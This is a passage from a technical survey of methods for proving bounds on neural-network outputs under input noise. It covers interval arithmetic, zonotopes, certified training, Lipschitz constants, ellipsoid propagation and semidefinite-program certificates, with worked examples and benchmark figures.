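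Affine arithmetic adds no overestimation at affine layers. At an unstable neuron, whose pre-activation ranges over [L, U] with L < 0 < U, it replaces ReLU with a linear function and adds a new variable that covers the largest possible error. Krukowski and colleagues use the line that is zero at L and equals τU at U, where τ is a number between 0 and 1. They choose τ = U/(U − L) because it is quick to compute and gave reasonably little overestimation in their experiments.

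In the example, the input square becomes x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5t₁ and x₂ = 0.5t₂. Both pre-activations range over [−0.5, 1.5], so τ is 0.75 and the line has slope 0.5625. Each ReLU is then a linear function plus an error of at most 0.328 in either direction. When the two are subtracted, t₁ cancels and

y = 0.5625t₂ + 0.328t₃ − 0.328t₄

which lies in [−1.219, 1.219]. This is much better than the [−1.5, 1.5] that IBP gives on the same square. With τ = 1 the formulas give [−1.125, 1.125], which would certify the permitted range of ±1.2. The quick choice of τ therefore isn't always the best one. The sets that affine arithmetic describes are called zonotopes, and several other verifiers use them.

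Affine arithmetic becomes slower as it adds variables, at most one for each unstable neuron. Doubleton arithmetic, the second technique, limits their number. It describes a set as all points x + Cr + Qq, where r and q range over boxes. The term Cr tracks the linear effect of the input, and Qq collects the errors from all the activations so far. After each nonlinear layer, the algorithm chooses a new coordinate system Q and encloses the old and new errors together in a box aligned with its axes. Some wrapping remains, but well-chosen axes keep it small. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the widest layer's size.

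Krukowski and colleagues compared the methods on boxes around points near the decision boundaries of image classifiers. They measured the widest output interval against the spread of outputs from 1,000 random inputs in the same box. On conventionally trained networks, IBP soon gave intervals of width 1 for a class probability, which are uninformative because every probability lies between 0 and 1. Affine and doubleton arithmetic gave nearly identical, much narrower intervals. For the medium and large digit classifiers, the affine intervals came close to the sampled spread. Random samples rarely reach the extreme outputs, so the affine intervals overestimate the true range by less than the remaining gap. The program also controls rounding errors, so its bounds hold for inexact arithmetic.

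Doubleton arithmetic was too slow even for a small convolutional network on colour images. Krukowski and colleagues recommend affine arithmetic, which was orders of magnitude faster on large networks.

### Splitting the input and approximating the activations

Another way to tighten IBP's bounds is to split the input set into small boxes, propagate each one separately, and combine the results. IBP overestimates the output range less on a small box because the neurons' values vary less.

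In the example, cutting the input square into four equal squares does not improve the bound. The square with x₁ between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 0.5 still has an upper bound of 1.5, since h₁ can reach 1.5 and h₂ can fall to 0. With k slices per sensor, for k of at least 2, the combined bound is ±(1 + 1/k). Ten slices per sensor give ±1.1, which would certify the permitted range, but require 100 runs of IBP. Halving the remaining slack requires four times as many runs.

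Each added input multiplies the number of boxes. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility*, use a grid of boxes to find states from which a controller can keep a neural model of a vehicle safe. The number of boxes is the product, over all state variables, of the variable's range divided by the box size, rounded up. This is manageable for a few variables, but an estimator that reads two sensors at five time steps has ten inputs, and dividing each into ten slices would make ten billion boxes. Splitting only the undecided boxes reduces the work, but in the worst case it still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

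Another idea is to enclose the activation functions more tightly. In *Reducing Overestimation in Interval Neural Networks Using Certified Polynomial Approximations and Partitioning*, Reyna-Cruz, Ruiz-Rohena and colleagues propose this for clinical networks, where measurements vary between instruments and operators. They replace an activation function with a degree-5 polynomial, compute a proven bound on the approximation error, and widen the polynomial's interval by that amount. They then divide the input range into three parts and fit a separate polynomial to each.

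| Function on [−2, 2] | One polynomial | Three polynomials | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | [−4.306, 4.306] | [−1.378, 1.378] | [−0.964, 0.964] |
| sigmoid | [−0.189, 1.189] | [0.066, 0.934] | [0.119, 0.881] |

Dividing the range works much better than using a single polynomial, but it can't improve on standard IBP, which gets the true range from the two endpoints because both functions are increasing. The three polynomials for tanh differ from the function by less than 0.0004, so nearly all the extra width of their bounds comes from evaluating them with interval arithmetic. Polynomials could help if they preserved the relations between neurons from layer to layer, as affine arithmetic does, but Reyna-Cruz and colleagues tested the two functions only in isolation, not in a network.

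### Why training with interval bounds works

The slack depends on the weights, so training can reduce it. For each training image, Gowal and colleagues use IBP to compute the worst scores the bounds allow, taking the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bound for every other class. They train the network to classify the image correctly even with these scores. To keep training stable, they combine the loss on these scores with the ordinary loss and gradually increase the noise size from zero.

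The interval bounds on the resulting networks have little slack. Gowal and colleagues tested the networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, they let the noise change each value by up to 8/255. Using IBP alone, they proved that at most 68.44% of the test images could be misclassified, and a solver that needed far more computation lowered this only to 67.96%. The gap was larger for noise of up to 2/255, where IBP gave 55.88% and the solver gave 49.98%.

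Mao and colleagues explain how the weights adapt to training with IBP. In a linear network with one hidden layer, IBP is exact if, for every input and output, the effects through all the hidden neurons have the same sign, because they then cannot cancel. The example network breaks this condition, since x₁ raises y through h₁ and lowers it through h₂. Training with IBP penalises wide boxes, which pushes the weights towards the condition.

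This condition restricts what the network can compute. If a linear network has d inputs and d outputs, its overall weight matrix has d² signs, but only 2d − 1 of them can be chosen freely under the condition, or 19 out of 100 when d is 10. This helps explain why networks trained with IBP are less accurate.

Mao and colleagues measured both effects on CIFAR-10 at noise 2/255, using a version of tightness for very small boxes. Adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs altered to cause errors, gave a tightness of 0.001 and an accuracy of 81.2% on clean images. Training with IBP gave a tightness of 0.803 and an accuracy of 63.0%. SABR, which propagates only a small box around an altered input during training, reached a tightness of 0.182, but a more precise verifier certified 57.7% of test images for the SABR network, compared with 51.3% for the IBP network. The small box makes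 SABR's training loss unsound, but the certificates are still sound because the verifier computes them after training for the full noise set.

Loose bounds train networks better than tight ones. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites earlier findings that tighter bounds make the training loss less continuous and harder to minimise. The leading methods therefore combine IBP with adversarial training. MTL-IBP adds the two losses with adjustable weights. AD-CERT, the paper's method, replaces the adversarial loss with one that trains the network to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher". For noise of 2/255, the teacher classified 72.41% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under a strong attack, but a verifier given 1,000 seconds per image could not certify any of the first ten. The network trained with AD-CERT had a verified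 accuracy of 65.08%.

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) retuned the older methods with an automated search. The table gives accuracy on clean images, then verified accuracy, with one tuned setting each for IBP and MTL-IBP. Tiny ImageNet is a harder set of photographs.

| Images and noise size | IBP, tuned by Kaulen and colleagues | MTL-IBP, tuned by Kaulen and colleagues | AD-CERT |
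|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 69.18% / 55.99% | 79.87% / 64.54% | 79.21% / 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.98% / 35.35% | 54.18% / 35.27% | 53.69% / 35.84% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 32.12% / 21.60% | 39.75% / 30.67% | 40.06% / 28.19% |

The newer methods clearly improve on IBP when the noise is small, but at 8/255 all three verify about 35% of the images. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger noise sizes has stalled. Tuning can matter as much as the method. Melis and colleagues report that AD-CERT has the best verified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, but they compare it with an earlier MTL-IBP result of 27.73%, and the retuned MTL-IBP scores higher than AD-CERT.

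The figures for IBP and MTL-IBP are somewhat optimistic because Kaulen and colleagues chose settings using the test images, as is customary in the field. When they used separate CIFAR-10 images to choose settings, every method did worse at 2/255.

Certifying these networks also takes more than IBP. For an earlier MTL-IBP network at 2/255, a fast verifier based on linear bounds certified 51.35% of the images, while a complete verifier certified 63.24%. Complete verification of the MTL-IBP networks that Kaulen and colleagues selected for this noise size took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced the total to 208 hours and did not change the best trade-offs between clean and verified accuracy.

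## Propagating an ellipsoid one layer at a time

Unlike a box, an ellipsoid can tilt to follow the dependence between neurons. It therefore passes through affine layers without loss, and only the activation functions add conservatism.

### Affine layers are exact

Every point of the ellipsoid E(c, P) has the form c + Γu, where Γ is a matrix with ΓΓᵀ = P and u is a vector of length at most 1. An affine layer turns this point into

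W(c + Γu) + b = (Wc + b) + (WΓ)u

This is again a centre plus a matrix times u. The new shape matrix is (WΓ)(WΓ)ᵀ = WPWᵀ, so the layer maps E(c, P) exactly onto E(Wc + b, WPWᵀ).

In the example network, the formula turns the input disc of radius 0.5 into a disc of pre-activations with centre (0.5, 0.5) and radius 0.707. Rotations don't loosen the bound either. The eight 45-degree rotations make an IBP box 16 times too wide, but they return a disc or an ellipse exactly to where it started.

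The result is exact only if the ellipsoid can tilt. To save time, some large verifiers replace it with an upright (axis-aligned) ellipsoid. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can widen the ellipsoid in the directions where it is thin. For two errors, each with variance 2 and with covariance 1.9, the smallest upright ellipse that contains the tilted one is 6.2 times as wide along the tilted one's short axis.

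### What ReLU does to an ellipsoid

ReLU moves every point to the nearest point with no negative coordinates, so *The Geometric Structure of Fully-Connected ReLU Layers* (2023) treats a ReLU layer as an affine map followed by a projection. If the pre-activations fill the unit disc around the origin, ReLU leaves the upper right quarter in place and moves everything else onto that quarter's two straight edges. The image is a quarter disc with an area of 0.785, which is not an ellipse.

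The smallest disc enclosing this image has its centre at (0.5, 0.5), a radius of 0.707 and an area of 1.571, twice the area of the image. The smallest enclosing ellipse has its short axis along the diagonal and an area of 1.220, which is still 55% larger than the image.

In higher dimensions, the smallest ellipsoid has no simple formula. *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* (2021) approaches it, for a related kind of network, by solving larger and larger semidefinite programs. Layer-by-layer methods produce a looser ellipsoid but compute it quickly.

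### Balls and the Lipschitz constant

ReLU never increases the distance between two points, so if z lies within r of c, then ReLU(z) lies within r of ReLU(c). If c has no negative coordinates, ReLU(c) equals c, so the ball of radius r around c contains its image under ReLU.

This is enough to solve the example. The pre-activations fill the disc of radius 0.707 around (0.5, 0.5), so the values after ReLU lie in the same disc. The output is the difference between the two coordinates after ReLU. This difference is 0 at the centre and changes by at most 0.707 × √2 = 1 within the disc, so the computed range is [−1, 1], which is the true range. IBP gave [−1.207, 1.207] from the same disc. The ball is not always this tight. For the unit disc around the origin, it is the whole disc, which has four times the area of the true image.

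The argument fails for a tilted ellipsoid. For example, a thin ellipse centered at the origin might extend 1 along the direction (1, −1) and 0.1 along (1, 1). It contains (0.7, −0.7), which ReLU moves to (0.7, 0), far outside the ellipse. The argument does work for balls and upright ellipsoids, so the method has to enclose a tilted ellipsoid in one of these before applying ReLU.

Repeating these steps through the network gives a very simple certificate. Let ‖W‖ be the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Each affine layer turns a ball of radius r into an ellipsoid that fits in a ball of radius ‖W‖r, and ReLU does not increase the radius. The centre simply follows the network's own computation, so for every x within r of c,

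‖f(x) − f(c)‖ ≤ ‖Wᴸ‖ ⋯ ‖W¹‖ ‖W⁰‖ r

The network's Lipschitz constant is the smallest number that can replace the product for all pairs of inputs. In the example network, both spectral norms are √2, so their product is 2. A disc of radius 0.5 therefore gives ±1 again. If the noise set is an ellipsoid E(c, P), replacing W⁰ with W⁰Γ and setting r = 1 accounts for the ellipsoid's shape exactly in the first layer.

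*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) derives a test for classifiers from the scores at c. If L bounds the Lipschitz constant and the top score exceeds every other score by at least m, noise of size up to m/(√2 L) cannot change the class. With m = 3 and L = 10, that limit is 0.21. The √2 appears because the smallest change in the scores that closes the gap lowers the top score and raises the other by equal amounts. Bounding the margin directly, as with IBP, gives a result at least as tight.

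The constant depends only on the weights, so engineers compute it once. Each new reading then needs only one ordinary forward pass, which suits a sensor system that makes a prediction every few milliseconds.

How well the certificate works depends on how the network was trained. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, trained image classifiers to keep the product of norms small. On the largest, with about 65,000 neurons, the product certified 47.5% of CIFAR-10 test images for noise in a ball of radius 8/255, and computing it took 1.2 seconds in total. A leading verifier based on linear bounds certified 2.5% and took 47 seconds per image. Attacks showed that no method could certify more than 72.5%. But on five networks trained without this restriction, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues found that the product certified no images, although the upper limits set by attacks ranged from 53% to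 98.5%.

### A tighter estimate of the constant

The product assumes that every layer receives its input in the direction it stretches most. Consider the network

y₁ = 0.5 ReLU(2x₁), y₂ = 2 ReLU(0.5x₂)

Each layer has spectral norm 2, so the product of the norms is 4. But the factors 2 and 0.5 cancel in each coordinate, leaving y₁ = ReLU(x₁) and y₂ = ReLU(x₂), so the Lipschitz constant is 1. The product is larger because multiplying the norms amounts to replacing the ellipsoid between the layers with a ball that encloses it.

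LipSDP, the method that Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues propose, uses a semidefinite program to find a better bound. Compare two inputs that differ by Δx. Let Δh be the resulting difference in the pre-activations and Δa the difference after the activation function. The slope of ReLU between any two points lies between 0 and 1, so every neuron i satisfies

Δaᵢ(Δhᵢ − Δaᵢ) ≥ 0

For one hidden layer, Δh = W⁰Δx and the output changes by W¹Δa. LipSDP looks for the smallest L² for which some non-negative weights λᵢ satisfy

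L²‖Δx‖² − ‖W¹Δa‖² ≥ Σ λᵢΔaᵢ(Δhᵢ − Δaᵢ)

for all vectors Δx and Δa. Every term on the right is non-negative for the real network, so the left side is too, and L bounds the Lipschitz constant. Moving everything to one side leaves a quadratic expression in Δx and Δa that must never be negative. This means that a certain matrix, which depends linearly on L² and the λᵢ, must have no negative eigenvalues.

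In the small network above, LipSDP finds the true constant of 1 if each neuron has its own weight. A faster version with one weight per layer gives 2.125, compared with the product bound of 4.

The original paper also proposed a version with extra constraints for pairs of neurons and described it as the most accurate. That version is wrong. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, built a small tanh network that closely follows a cosine, so its slope reaches about 1. The paired version would certify an arbitrarily small Lipschitz constant for it. The mistake lies in how it compares two neurons. Suppose one ReLU's input rises from −1.5 to 0 and another's from 0 to 1. The first input rises by more, but the first output does not change at all while the second rises by 1. The paired constraint rules this out. (The inequality |ReLU(h₁) − ReLU(h₂)|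 ≤ |h₁ − h₂|, which compares two neurons at the same input, remains valid.)

Even the correct versions are slow. With one weight per neuron, computing the bound for a network with a single hidden layer took 5 seconds for 500 neurons and 12 minutes for 3,000. To handle 500 layers of 100 neurons each, Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues split the network into five-layer pieces and multiplied the pieces' constants. This also took 12 minutes, but it reintroduces some of the looseness of the product of norms. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), methods based on LipSDP still scale much worse than the product of norms. ECLipsE, a later variant, processes the layers in sequence, and its memory use does not grow with depth, according to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026).

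The extra computation does not always improve the result much. In the *SDP-CROWN* experiments, LipSDP ran without splitting on three of the nine networks, where it took up to an hour and raised verified accuracy by only one to two percentage points over the product. These networks had been trained to make the product small, so LipSDP had less slack to remove.

A global constant must also cover inputs far from the current reading. If the sensors in the example network read (−5, 0), both neurons are off throughout the disc of radius 0.5 and the output is always 0, but the Lipschitz certificate still allows ±1. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) tightens the bound by computing slope limits for each neuron over the given input region. A neuron that stays off has slope 0, and one that stays on has slope 1. As the region shrinks, the bound approaches the size of the network's derivative, but engineers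 must recompute it for each region.

### Projecting onto half-spaces

Applying ReLU to n neurons is equivalent to n projections in a row, each onto the half-space where one coordinate is non-negative. In *Provable adversarial robustness by propagating ellipsoids*, Winston and Wong handle these projections one at a time. Each projection leaves the part of the ellipsoid already in the half-space where it is and moves the rest onto the boundary. They then use a closed formula to compute a new ellipsoid that contains both parts.

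The formula builds on the ellipsoid method, a classic algorithm for solving linear inequalities. If a plane with normal vector a cuts E(c, P) in half through its centre, the smallest ellipsoid around one half has the shape matrix

n²/(n² − 1) · [P − 2/(n + 1) · (Pa)(Pa)ᵀ/(aᵀPa)]

where n is the dimension. The update is cheap because it only subtracts the product of a column vector and a row vector, a matrix of rank one, and rescales the result. Winston and Wong add further steps of this kind to cover the part that moves onto the boundary.

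The unit disc shows how the slack builds up. Projecting it onto the half-plane x₁ ≥ 0 gives a half disc with an area of 1.571, and the smallest ellipse around that has an area of 2.418. Projecting this ellipse onto x₂ ≥ 0 and enclosing the result gives an area of 1.861. The true image is the quarter disc with an area of 0.785, so the final ellipse has 2.4 times that area, while the smallest ellipse around the quarter disc has only 1.55 times that area. The slack is worse in high dimensions. With 100 neurons, the smallest ellipsoid around half of an ellipsoid still has 99.5% of the original volume.

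Winston and Wong limit crossings by replacing ReLU with projections onto a small number of half-spaces. They report reasonable accuracy on the MNIST digits with far fewer projections than the 6,256 hidden neurons. The method is therefore better suited to networks designed for it than to existing ReLU networks.

The comparison is with a linear programming method that also trains the network for certification. Robust error is 100% minus the verified accuracy, measured here for noise in a ball of radius 1.58.

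| Training and certification method | Robust error | Ordinary error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 55.47% | 11.86% |
| Ellipsoids | 42.50% | 4.36% |

These figures come from unpublished, undated slides. The comparison also involves two separately trained networks, so it does not isolate the effect of tighter bounds. When Winston and Wong trained a network with the linear programming method, certifying it with ellipsoids gave the same certified accuracy as certifying it with linear programming. Neither method could certify an adversarially trained network. The ellipsoids became too loose after many crossings. Optimizing over all layers jointly avoids this problem because it needs no intermediate ellipsoids.

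With k half-spaces and n hidden neurons, updating the full shape matrix takes on the order of kn² operations. Winston and Wong instead store the updates as a chain of vectors, which takes on the order of k²n operations. For 100 half-spaces and 6,256 neurons, this is about 63 times fewer operations. They had not yet scaled the method to CIFAR-10.

### Linearising smooth activations

Functions such as tanh and the sigmoid are smooth, so they are almost linear over a small region. Rauh and Jaulin (2021), in *A computationally inexpensive algorithm for determining outer and inner enclosures*, use this property to enclose the image of an ellipsoid under any differentiable map g whose derivative matrix A at the centre c is invertible. They do not test the method on neural networks, but applying tanh or the sigmoid to each neuron in a layer meets the condition, because A is then diagonal with positive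 entries.

The linear approximation of g turns E(c, P) into E(g(c), APAᵀ). Choose coordinates in which this ellipsoid is the unit ball. In these coordinates, the true image of each point differs from its linear approximation by the remainder. If the remainder is never longer than ρ, the whole image lies in the ball of radius 1 + ρ. Back in the original coordinates, this ball is the ellipsoid

E(g(c), (1 + ρ)²APAᵀ)

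To bound ρ, the algorithm finds the smallest box around E(c, P), which extends √Pᵢᵢ from the centre along axis i. It then uses interval arithmetic to bound how much the derivative of g can differ from A over this box. If ρ is below 1, replacing 1 + ρ with 1 − ρ gives an ellipsoid that lies within the true image. The gap between the two ellipsoids bounds how conservative the step is.

The table shows the method's results for the example network with tanh in place of ReLU. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so the ball argument also works here. IBP computes its first-layer bounds directly from the disc.

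| Noise radius | True range | IBP | Ball | Linearisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ±0.81 | ±1.04 | ±1.00 | ±1.47 |
| 0.05 | ±0.079 | ±0.111 | ±0.100 | ±0.086 |

With large noise, linearisation gives the loosest bound, because the slope of tanh varies between 0.30 and 1 over the region. With noise ten times smaller, it gives the tightest bound, because it uses the actual slope of 0.79 at the centre, while the ball method uses a slope of 1.

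Rauh and Jaulin find the same pattern with a model of a car whose speed and direction are uncertain. The model preserves volume, so any growth in the enclosure's volume is overestimation. When the uncertainty parameter was 1/4, one step multiplied the ellipsoid's volume by 37.7 and the volume of an interval box by 9.4. At 1/8 the factors were 3.3 and 3.8, and at 1/64 they were 1.02 and 1.25.

### Adding an ellipsoid for the remainder

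Instead of inflating one ellipsoid in every direction, one can enclose the remainder in an ellipsoid of its own and add the two. The sum of two sets contains every sum of a point from one and a point from the other. The sum of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid, but it always lies in

E(c₁ + c₂, (1 + 1/β)P₁ + (1 + β)P₂)

for any β > 0. To prove this, pick a direction w and let s₁ = √(wᵀP₁w) and s₂ = √(wᵀP₂w) be the distances that the two ellipsoids extend in that direction. Their sum extends s₁ + s₂, and

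(s₁ + s₂)² = s₁² + 2s₁s₂ + s₂² ≤ (1 + 1/β)s₁² + (1 + β)s₂²

because 2s₁s₂ is at most s₁²/β + βs₂². The right side is the squared extent of the outer ellipsoid, so that ellipsoid reaches at least as far as the sum in every direction.

Halder (2018), in *On the Parameterized Computation of Minimum Volume Outer Ellipsoid of Minkowski Sum*, compares ways to choose β. Setting β = √(trace P₁/trace P₂) minimises the sum of the squared half-axes. Minimising the volume instead means solving

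Σ (1 − β²μᵢ)/(1 + βμᵢ) = 0

where the μᵢ are the eigenvalues of P₁⁻¹P₂. Halder proves that this equation has exactly one positive solution and gives fast algorithms for finding it.

This approach also works for ReLU, which has no derivative at zero. In the example, both pre-activations range over [−0.207, 1.207]. On this interval, ReLU(h) stays within 0.088 of the line 0.854h + 0.088. The linear part shrinks the disc's radius from 0.707 to 0.604. The two approximation errors lie in a square that fits in a disc of radius 0.125. The sum of the two discs has radius 0.729, so the output lies in [−1.03, 1.03]. This is within the permitted range of ±1.2, so the prediction is certified.

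The weak point is that a single ellipsoid fits the remainders of many neurons loosely. If m unstable neurons have remainders of up to εᵢ, the ellipsoid with diagonal entries mεᵢ² contains them all, but it extends √m εᵢ along each axis. With 100 unstable neurons, that is ten times each neuron's remainder bound.

### When neurons switch off

A ReLU neuron that is off for every allowed input always outputs 0. The ellipsoid then has no width along that neuron's axis, and its shape matrix P has a zero row and column. Flat ellipsoids also arise when a layer has more neurons than the one before. For example, if two sensor inputs feed 50 neurons, WPWᵀ has at most two non-zero eigenvalues.

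A flat ellipsoid is a valid set, but its matrix P has no inverse, so (x − c)ᵀP⁻¹(x − c) ≤ 1 can't define it. *Using Ellipsoidal Domains to Analyze Control Systems Software* (2009) distinguishes a way of storing ellipsoids that allows flat ones from another that allows cylinders unbounded in some directions. For neural networks, software should store P or Γ rather than P⁻¹, because c + Γu still describes a flat ellipsoid and a linear function wᵀx still ranges over wᵀc ± √(wᵀPw).

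A more serious error can occur when a neuron is off at the ellipsoid's centre but on in other parts of it. Suppose the neuron's pre-activation ranges from −0.6 to 0.4, with the centre at −0.1. The derivative of ReLU at the centre is 0, so linearising there gives an ellipsoid with zero width along this axis. The true output reaches 0.4, but inflating the ellipsoid by 1 + ρ leaves the width at zero. Rauh and Jaulin exclude this case by requiring an invertible derivative, and a program that ignored this requirement could issue a false certificate.

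Louédec, Jaulin and Viel (2023), in *Calcul englobant de l'image ellipsoïdale dans le cas singulier*, extend the method to such cases. They use a singular value decomposition of AΓ to find the directions in which the linearised ellipsoid is flat. In each flat direction, they set the width to the largest distance the true image moves from its centre, which is 0.4 for this neuron, and then inflate the ellipsoid. The separate ellipsoid for the remainder also solves the problem, because it gives every unstable neuron a positive width and leaves zero width only for neurons that stay off throughout.

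## Bounding the whole network with one semidefinite program

Layer-by-layer methods enclose the image of each layer in a new ellipsoid, and the slack from each step carries over to the next. Fazlyab and colleagues instead describe each neuron by a few inequalities that its input and output always satisfy. From these inequalities and the input ellipsoid, they compute the smallest ellipsoid guaranteed to contain every output. This computation is a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex optimization problem in which certain matrices must have no negative eigenvalues.

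### ReLU as a set of quadratic conditions

Let h be a neuron's pre-activation and z = ReLU(h) its output. Three conditions describe ReLU exactly:

z ≥ h, z ≥ 0, z² = hz

The equation leaves only z = 0 or z = h, and the two inequalities pick the larger of them.

A fourth condition compares two neurons i and j:

(zᵢ − zⱼ)² ≤ (zᵢ − zⱼ)(hᵢ − hⱼ)

It holds because the slope of ReLU between any two points lies between 0 and 1, so zᵢ − zⱼ never has the opposite sign to hᵢ − hⱼ and is never larger in magnitude.

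Now multiply each condition by a weight, called a multiplier, and add everything up:

Σᵢ [λᵢ(hᵢzᵢ − zᵢ²) + νᵢ(zᵢ − hᵢ) + ηᵢzᵢ] + Σᵢ﹤ⱼ λᵢⱼ[(zᵢ − zⱼ)(hᵢ − hⱼ) − (zᵢ − zⱼ)²] ≥ 0

The multipliers νᵢ, ηᵢ and λᵢⱼ must be non-negative. Each λᵢ can have either sign, because the expression it multiplies is always zero. The result is a quadratic constraint, a quadratic inequality that every input-output pair of the activation function satisfies. In matrix form, with h, z and the number 1 stacked into one vector, it is

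(h, z, 1)ᵀ Q (h, z, 1) ≥ 0

where Q has the block rows

[0, T, −ν]

[T, −2T, ν + η]

[−νᵀ, (ν + η)ᵀ, 0]

The matrix T is the diagonal matrix of the λᵢ plus a term λᵢⱼ(eᵢ − eⱼ)(eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ for each pair, where eᵢ is the i-th unit vector. Multiplying this out gives twice the sum above.

The companion paper, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, published in *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control*, extends the idea to other activation functions. The resulting program is called DeepSDP. For z = tanh(h), it uses the condition (z − αh)(z − βh) ≤ 0, which places z between the lines αh and βh. For example, if h lies between −0.207 and 1.207, tanh(h) lies between 0.69h and h. Narrower bounds on h bring the two lines closer together.

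### The S-procedure

The input ellipsoid E(c, P) also gives a quadratic inequality:

1 − (x − c)ᵀP⁻¹(x − c) ≥ 0

The unknown output ellipsoid is the set of all y with ‖Ay + d‖² ≤ 1, where A is symmetric with positive eigenvalues. This is the ellipsoid E(−A⁻¹d, A⁻²), so A and d determine its shape and centre.

The S-procedure, a standard tool of control theory, turns the inclusion into a condition on a sum. For a network with one hidden layer, h = W⁰x + b⁰ and y = W¹z + b¹. Suppose a multiplier τ ≥ 0 and suitable multipliers in Q make

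τ[1 − (x − c)ᵀP⁻¹(x − c)] + (h, z, 1)ᵀ Q (h, z, 1) + [‖Ay + d‖² − 1] ≤ 0

for all vectors x and z. If x is an allowed input and z contains the real neuron outputs, the first two terms are non-negative. The third term therefore cannot be positive, so y lies in the ellipsoid.

The example network shows how this works. Its inputs lie in the disc of radius 0.5 around (0.5, 0), which gives

1 − 4(x₁ − 0.5)² − 4x₂² ≥ 0

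The output is y = z₁ − z₂, and h₁ − h₂ = 2x₂, so the pair inequality becomes

2x₂y − y² ≥ 0

Take the first inequality once and the second twice, and add y² − 1, which is the output term for the interval [−1, 1]. The sum is

−4(x₁ − 0.5)² − (y − 2x₂)²

which is never positive. The program therefore certifies [−1, 1], the exact output range. IBP could not prove this. The proof also works on the square around the disc, because there 1 − 4x₂² ≥ 0 can replace the first inequality.

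The pair inequality gives the shortest proof here, but the single-neuron conditions alone are enough to prove the bounds [−1, 1] on the disc. The multipliers then produce three squares instead of two.

### From the sum to a matrix inequality

Let ξ be the vector that stacks x, z and 1. Each of the three terms in the S-procedure is a quadratic function of ξ with its own matrix.

- The input part M_in comes from the input ellipsoid. Its block rows are τ[−P⁻¹, 0, P⁻¹c], [0, 0, 0] and τ[cᵀP⁻¹, 0, 1 − cᵀP⁻¹c].
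- The network part is M_net = BᵀQB, where B turns (x, z, 1) into (h, z, 1). Its block rows are [W⁰, 0, b⁰], [0, I, 0] and [0, 0, 1].
- The output part is M_out = FᵀF − eeᵀ, where F = [0, AW¹, Ab¹ + d] and e is the vector (0, …, 0, 1).

The sum is never positive exactly when

M_in + M_net + M_out ⪯ 0

where ⪯ 0 means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalues.

The input part contains P⁻¹, which does not exist for a flat ellipsoid. In that case, we can write x = c + Γu, as before, and treat u as the input.

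One obstacle remains. Semidefinite programs need matrices that depend linearly on the unknowns. M_in and M_net do, but FᵀF contains products of the unknowns in A and d. The Schur complement, a standard identity for block matrices, removes these products. Let N = M_in + M_net − eeᵀ, so that the condition reads N + FᵀF ⪯ 0. It is equivalent to a condition on a larger matrix with the block rows

[N, Fᵀ]

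[F, −I]

which must also have no positive eigenvalues. To check this, multiply the larger matrix on both sides by a vector with parts p and q. The result is

pᵀNp + 2qᵀFp − qᵀq = pᵀ(N + FᵀF)p − ‖q − Fp‖²

For a given p, the left side is largest when q = Fp, which makes the last term zero. So the left side is never positive if and only if pᵀ(N + FᵀF)p is never positive. No block of the larger matrix contains F more than once, so the matrix is linear in A and d.

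### Choosing the smallest ellipsoid

The volume of the output ellipsoid is proportional to 1/det A. Fazlyab and colleagues therefore minimise the convex function −log det A subject to the matrix inequality. The solution is the smallest-volume output ellipsoid that this method can certify.

Hashemi and colleagues offer −trace A as an alternative objective, which is simpler but can lead to a worse ellipsoid. The eigenvalues of A are the reciprocals of the ellipsoid's half-axis lengths. An ellipse with half-axes 0.1 and 10 therefore has trace A = 10.1, while a disc of radius 0.5 has trace A = 4. Between the two, minimizing −trace A selects the ellipse, even though its area is four times as large.

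Neither objective takes the permitted region S into account. If S is defined by linear limits, such as a maximum pressure, the user can instead bound the output in the direction of each limit. The output term then becomes wᵀy − δ for a fixed direction w, and the program minimises the bound δ. This takes one program per limit, so a classifier with ten classes needs nine, one for each margin.

Solvers return approximate solutions, so the final matrix may have a tiny positive eigenvalue ε. The certificate then does not quite hold as computed, but enlarging the ellipsoid slightly corrects this. For a real input, the sum in the S-procedure is at most ε(‖x‖² + ‖z‖² + 1), and interval bounds limit ‖x‖ and ‖z‖. If ε is 10⁻⁷ and ‖x‖² + ‖z‖² is at most 10,000, enlarging the ellipsoid by 0.05% is enough.

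### More layers and several input ellipsoids

The theorem for one hidden layer can be applied layer by layer, using the output ellipsoid of one program as the input ellipsoid of the next. This brings back the intermediate ellipsoids and requires each to have positive width in every direction. Fazlyab and colleagues guarantee this only if no layer is wider than the one before and the weight matrices have full rank. A network that feeds two sensor readings into 50 neurons violates the first condition.

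DeepSDP handles all the layers at once. It stacks the input and the outputs of every hidden layer into one vector **z**, so that one matrix and one bias vector give every pre-activation in the network as an affine function of **z**. A single quadratic constraint covers all the neurons. The rest of the method stays the same, but it uses ellipsoids only for the input and the final output.

Because all the neurons use the same activation function, the pair inequality also holds between neurons in different layers. Fazlyab and colleagues found that these cross-layer pairs tightened the bounds considerably in deep networks. Pairs within the same layer made no difference in their experiments.

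An estimator that reads several past measurements has one input ellipsoid for each. Hashemi and colleagues give each ellipsoid its own multiplier, so the input term becomes

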